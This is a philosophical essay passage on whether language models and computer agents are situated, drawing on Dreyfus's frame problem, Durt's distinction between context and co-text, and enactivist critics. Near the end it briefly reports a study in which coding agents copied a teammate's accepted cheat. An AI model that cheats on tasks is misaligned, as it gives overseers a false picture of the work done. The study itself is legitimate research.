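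Later work has weakened the broader claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that some common measures of similarity rise just because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still matched on which items were neighbours. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Sophia Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language models fell considerably when they used millions of items instead of about a thousand. In a small collection, a terrier's nearest neighbour may be any other dog, but in a very large one, two models match only if they make the same fine distinctions between terriers.

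Even if models converged strongly, this could be because they all learned the same structure in the world, or because they all learned from things that people wrote, photographed and labelled. The same question arises about OpenAI's and Anthropic's refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the companies' models found independently after learning from much the same literature.

### Abstract concepts from particular sentences

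People wrote every sentence in a model's training data for some occasion, but training on them can produce abstract concepts because the model has to predict text from a huge number of occasions with one set of weights. This favours whatever the occasions have in common. For example, storing the opposites of 1,000 words separately in each of ten languages takes 10,000 links. If the words lead to concepts shared by all ten languages, 1,000 links between concepts are enough, and the connections between words and concepts are useful for many other predictions.

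Saving space cannot be the only reason models share concepts across languages, because Anthropic's larger model shared more than the smaller one. Sharing also lets a model use what it learned from English text when it predicts French.

Grammar provides a more controlled example. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs were next to each other. These models still chose the right verb when many words separated it from its subject, so they had learned more than patterns between neighbouring words. In another experiment, erasing the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity impaired its choice of verb, which shows that the model was using that information.

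A concept learned in particular situations can therefore still apply in new ones. This weakens the argument Brown and his co-authors based on how people learn words.

Text also leaves things out, and these gaps can cause a model to fail. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly inferred that the person would expect chocolate, but often made the same inference when the bag was transparent. Later research found that many such errors disappeared when the problem stated that the person could see what was inside. The models could reason about beliefs but often failed to infer that someone can see into a transparent bag, which writers seldom mention because readers already know it.

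## Whether text in a prompt counts as a situation

People know without being told that they can see into a transparent bag. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2007) looked back on more than forty years of arguing that people pick up such knowledge by living among things, and that no list of facts can replace it. If he was right about what it takes to be in a situation, a language model has never been in one. Changing its prompt would then change only a text, and models' sensitivity to wording, documents and roles would not be evidence for situated cognition.

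### The robot and the teacup

His main objection to AI concerns the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with a robot that has to take a cup from a cupboard. The robot stores everything it knows as separate sentences, including where the cup is, where the teapot is, the date and the temperature of the room. Once it has taken the cup out, it has to update the sentence about the cup's location. The teapot hasn't moved and the room is no warmer, but if a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The problem is how the robot can find the sentences it needs to change without checking every one.

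Part of the difficulty was how to write the rules. A rule that moving an object changes its position doesn't imply that the object keeps its colour. A programmer who states every such non-effect separately needs an extra rule for almost every pairing of an action with a property, which means nearly 100,000 rules for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Logicians have largely solved this part by letting a program assume that nothing changes unless it has evidence to the contrary.

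That assumption is safe only for a robot that has already found all the changes, including the spoon. What it should check also depends on its task. It needs to check that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it needs to check the patch of shelf where the cup stood. Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) describes this broader frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can think and act in ways that suit what is relevant in context. Fast searching doesn't solve it. A search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone has to realise that the two are relevant.

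### A regress of rules

Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, thought that a few million facts would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus replied that the real problem was knowing which facts were relevant.

1. Which facts are relevant depends on the situation. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its past races and its jockey, but on a particular day the decisive fact may be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod.
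2. A program that has only explicit facts needs a rule for picking out the relevant ones. Minsky proposed "frames", descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list the facts that normally matter there.
3. To choose the right frame, the program has to recognise that it is at a birthday party, and for that it needs to know which features of the scene are relevant. This takes another frame, and so on without end.
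4. People escape the regress because they don't start with facts. Their needs, bodies and skills make some things stand out. When a classroom gets too warm, a teacher feels drawn to open a window. She attends to the chalk marks on the blackboard and ignores those on the desks.
5. A machine that has only explicit facts has nothing like this to stop the regress, so it cannot pick out what is relevant in an open-ended world.

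The regress shows that a program can't recognise every situation by applying another explicit rule, but it doesn't show that a body is the only alternative.

Dreyfus also criticized the situated programs of the 1980s. Pengi and Brooks's robots responded to their surroundings, but their designers had decided in advance what could be relevant, so in his view the programs and robots avoided the frame problem without solving it. He had more hope for the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how rabbits learn smells. In the model, when a hungry rabbit finds a carrot by smell, its brain strengthens connections according to how well the carrot satisfied its hunger, and each new smell that matters to the rabbit changes its responses to all the others. But Dreyfus thought a computer running such a model would also need a model of a body very much like ours, with our desires, pains and cultural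 background, and that there was no chance of anyone building that.

### Relevance without a body

The success of language models fits Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of explicit rules, since nobody wrote their common sense down as a list of facts. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart had already suggested that neural networks might do better than symbolic programs, because a network can learn to respond to many particular cases without anyone having a theory of the subject. Attention also stops the regress in which each rule needs another rule to select it. The network compares each token with all the others available to it, so it needs no rule for selecting which comparisons to make.

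But the brothers doubted that networks would generalise as people do. Any set of examples, such as the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, fits more than one rule. A designer can exclude the unwanted rules in advance, but then the network has only the common sense its designer built in for that task. They wrote that a network could share our sense of what is reasonable only if it also shared our needs, desires and emotions and had a humanlike body that could be injured.

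Language models have no such body, yet they usually pick out what matters in an ordinary request. Oka (2025) tried to test this ability on 13 models in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. Oka gave each model the role of a city guide and a list of ten facts, including an ice cream giveaway, mimosa in bloom, delayed trains and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. A user wanted to go to the library, and the model had to decide which facts affected the route. Then the user asked to continue to a museum by train, which made the delays relevant. Several commercial models scored consistently well, while the small open-weight models' scores varied. The test is small, though, and a list of ten facts is the kind of closed world Dreyfus criticized.

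Jo's car-wash question is harder in this respect because it doesn't mention the fact that matters. When the model told the user to walk, it failed in the way Dreyfus would have expected. But a new prompt layout usually corrected the answer without giving the model a body, so the lack of a body can't fully explain the failure. A follower of Dreyfus could point out that a person designed the layout and so supplied a human sense of what to consider first.

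A better defence is that models get their sense of relevance from people with bodies, who wrote the training text, often about things that mattered to them, and ranked answers in later training. A model can treat a nut allergy as relevant to a dinner invitation because many hosts and guests have cared about it. This defence keeps bodies as the source of relevance but drops the prediction that a machine would need its own. Dreyfus said a computer would need a detailed description of our bodies and motives, and the text of the internet may come closer to that than he thought possible.

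A defender of the abstract view can answer that where an ability came from doesn't settle what it is now. Doctors, for example, learn from books which symptoms matter in diseases they have never had. Language models also weaken part of Dreyfus's case about people. He described skilled action well, but he also argued that embodied skill had to explain how people recognize what is relevant, because every attempt to explain it with inner representations had failed. Now a system without a body can do much of what he thought required one. People may still do it the way he described, but the failure of 1970s programs is no longer enough to support that claim, which needs evidence from studies of people.

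In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) sides with Dreyfus against current models. Shakeri accepts that attention avoids the regress, but argues that it calculates relevance without caring about anything, and that AI systems therefore cannot recognise category errors or question their own goals. Wu and colleagues' impossible requests partially test this claim, because the right response is to reject the request. The best model avoided the trap only about half the time, so it was unreliable, but Shakeri's "cannot" is too strong.

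### Context and surrounding text

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text*, the philosopher Christoph Durt gives a more direct reason to deny that a prompt is a situation. He calls the text around a word its co-text. Context is much broader and includes the speaker's purpose, the listener's experience and the culture they share. For example, "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, and a reader may not be able to tell which from the words alone. By this definition, every experiment that changed the wording, documents or assigned role in a model's prompt changed only the co-text.

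The computer scientist Christopher Manning has argued that models learn meanings from the relations between words. For example, someone who hears that a shehnai is like a traditional Indian oboe learns something about the word without seeing the instrument. Durt answers that this works only for people who already understand some of the other words, and that a person with only the statistical relations between unknown symbols would never learn what any of them meant. He still thinks models do more than repeat text, and that co-text can make up for missing context remarkably well, because the patterns in writing come from people using words in real situations. Experiments on models can help show how well it does so.

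Durt also holds that adding sensors and motors would make no fundamental difference, since the model would only receive more data to relate to other data. But a similar description fits the brain. Dreyfus points out that an organism can receive only "mere physical energy" as input, and yet it experiences a meaningful world. If camera signals are only more co-text, it isn't obvious why nerve signals from an eye are more than that. Durt could reply that the whole person understands, not the brain. The fair comparison would then be with a model, its harness and the things they can act on, rather than the network alone.

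Arguments based on what a model receives in training can also commit the redescription fallacy, which is to treat a training task as a full account of what a system does. Millière and Buckner describe Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from written lists of moves. Researchers could read the board position from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip one square, the model's predictions changed to fit the rules for the altered board. The model had learned about the board from lists of moves alone. Later work suggests that it relied on many local rules of thumb, some of them conflicting, and a board game is much simpler than a concert. Durt could also accept the result, because he grants that models find complex patterns and denies only that this amounts to understanding.

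Millière and Buckner also present an argument that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world. On this argument, representation depends on whether training selected an internal state because it tracked some fact. Training that rewards accurate answers could select such states in a model without a camera, while giving a robot a camera doesn't guarantee that its states were selected this way. The argument depends on the people who rank the answers being able to tell which ones are true, because if they reward answers that merely sound right, training will select for sounding right.

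### When nothing is at stake

Anthony Chemero, a professor of philosophy and psychology at the University of Cincinnati, has a different objection. According to Neuroscience News' *Why AI is Not Like Human Intelligence*, he accepts that AI is intelligent in the everyday sense. But he denies that it is intelligent in the way people are, because people are living beings who have to survive and language models "don't give a damn".

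Dreyfus expected that a machine without needs would fail. Chemero thinks such a machine is a different kind of thing from people even when it succeeds, so no test score could prove him wrong. A chess program can beat every human player without caring whether it wins, and nobody concludes from this that people don't care about chess.

In 2024 the cognitive scientists Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann made a related argument about language, drawing on enactivism, the view that a mind arises from a living thing's activity in its surroundings. On their view, language is something people do together, with their bodies and at some risk, and written text only partly records it. A transcript of a quarrel leaves out the raised voices, and its readers don't risk losing a friend. However, two people can quarrel entirely by letter, so a text-only exchange can be real communication. On Birhane and McGann's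 view, a chatbot would still have nothing to lose in such an exchange.

Some enactivists grant models more. Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, argues that models "do" language without understanding it. He starts from Wittgenstein's example of a builder who trains a child to bring a slab at the call of "slab". After they have built enough towers from three blocks and a pyramid, the child may fetch the pyramid before the builder asks. The child has only learned what usually comes next, though the builder might think it knows the plan. Wallis suggests that models have absorbed human practices in a similar way, and that they go wrong where a practice depends on bodily experience. For example, they may suggest putting glue on pizza because they have never tasted glue. The comparison is imperfect, because the child predicts its own activities with real blocks, while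 a model trained on text predicts words that other people wrote.

Denying that models are situated also creates a problem for situated theorists. In 2026 models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If those models were in no situation, then a great deal of intelligence can exist outside one, as the abstract view implies. Critics can reply that the models drew on a situated human practice. But then training data and prompts do connect a model to that practice, and being situated becomes a matter of degree.

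### Models as cultural technology

Another reply is that the intelligence isn't the model's. In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and two colleagues argued in *Science* that large models are best understood as a cultural and social technology that lets people use what others have learned, as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies do. On this view, prompting a model is more like consulting a library than putting someone in a situation. A badly worded prompt may get a bad answer, just as a badly worded request may bring the wrong book, but neither is evidence about whether thinking depends on context.

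Millière and Buckner describe a similar view about meaning from the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald, who hold that a model's words are meaningful because the model passes on the meaning of the human writing in its training data. Lederman and Mahowald also point out a problem for this view, which is that a model can make a picture out of typed characters and invent a name for part of the picture. Nobody has used the name for that part before, so the model has no existing reference to pass on. They respond by allowing that a model has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most workable way to explain its behaviour.

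A language model can produce new theorems and still be comparable to a cultural technology, because technologies for pooling knowledge can also produce something new. A market, for example, can arrive at a price that no trader knew. But a model that is useful to society could also be an agent, just as an accountant can be part of a bureaucracy and still think. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose a middle category, the "agentic tool". An agentic tool has some autonomy in pursuing goals that people set, and the term doesn't imply humanlike intentions.

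### Agents that act on computers

The case for calling a model situated is strongest when its harness lets it act. Suppose a coding agent renames a function in a large program. Any file that still uses the old name now contains an error, so the agent has the same problem as the robot with the cup and the spoon. It could try to work out every consequence by reasoning, but it can also search the files, make the changes and run the program, and an error message may reveal what it missed. Brooks built his robots on the same idea, that "the best model of the world is the world itself". Running the program can still miss errors, so acting makes the frame problem easier but doesn't remove it.

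Durt would presumably still call the error message co-text. But unlike a passage in a fixed document, the message depends on what the agent has just done. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving one agent a working computer and another a recording of an earlier agent's session. Once the agent with the recording did something its predecessor hadn't, the messages would stop matching its actions. It should then solve fewer problems, and it might notice that its actions had no effect. A simulated computer that responded correctly would remove this disadvantage, but then the agent would have an environment to act in, as people do when they play a video game.

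Researchers have also used the technology behind language models to control robots. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that this brings AI much closer to embodied and situated accounts of the mind. Controlling a robot would not be enough for Chemero, since a robot can move around its environment without having bodily needs such as food.

The constitution claim is that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its environment. Its supporters draw on several ideas, which computer agents fit to different degrees.

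| Idea | Do computer agents satisfy it? | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and environment keep changing each other | Yes, one step at a time | Replace live responses with a recording |
| The environment does part of the work | Yes, through files and programs | Remove these and measure the loss |
| Experience changes what the agent notices | Partly, while the experience stays in the context window or notes | Compare an agent that did the work with one that reads its notes |
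| Things matter to the agent because it has needs | Probably not | Only for effects on behaviour |
| No context-free ability lies beneath | Disputed | Use scores in some environments to predict scores in others |

As with Otto's notebook, removing files or programs would not show whether they are part of the agent's intelligence or only tools for it.

The test of experience is closer to Dreyfus's concern. He held that people who know a city don't consult stored facts about it, because what they have learned changes how the streets look to them. Anything a language model learns while working must stay in its context window or its notes. Vaid's study of cheating suggests that most of this learning can be lost when only the notes are passed on. The influence of a teammate's accepted cheat nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A similar experiment on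 skill could measure how much of what an agent learns by doing a task can be put into words.

Needs are harder to test. Millière and Buckner describe Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to select actions that help it achieve a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet this standard. Desires require more, including a coherent set of learned goals, but most such systems get their goals from designers. Researchers could make an agent's continued operation depend on how well it managed a limited budget, and see whether it became better at noticing what was relevant. An improvement would support Dreyfus's idea that needs guide attention, but it would give Chemero no reason to change his mind, because it would not show that anything mattered to the agent.

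An agent that met every standard for being situated could still have a general ability. People are always in some situation, and defenders of the abstract view think people carry the same intelligence from one situation to the next. Researchers can therefore test whether an agent's success in some environments predicts its success in others without first agreeing on what counts as a situation.
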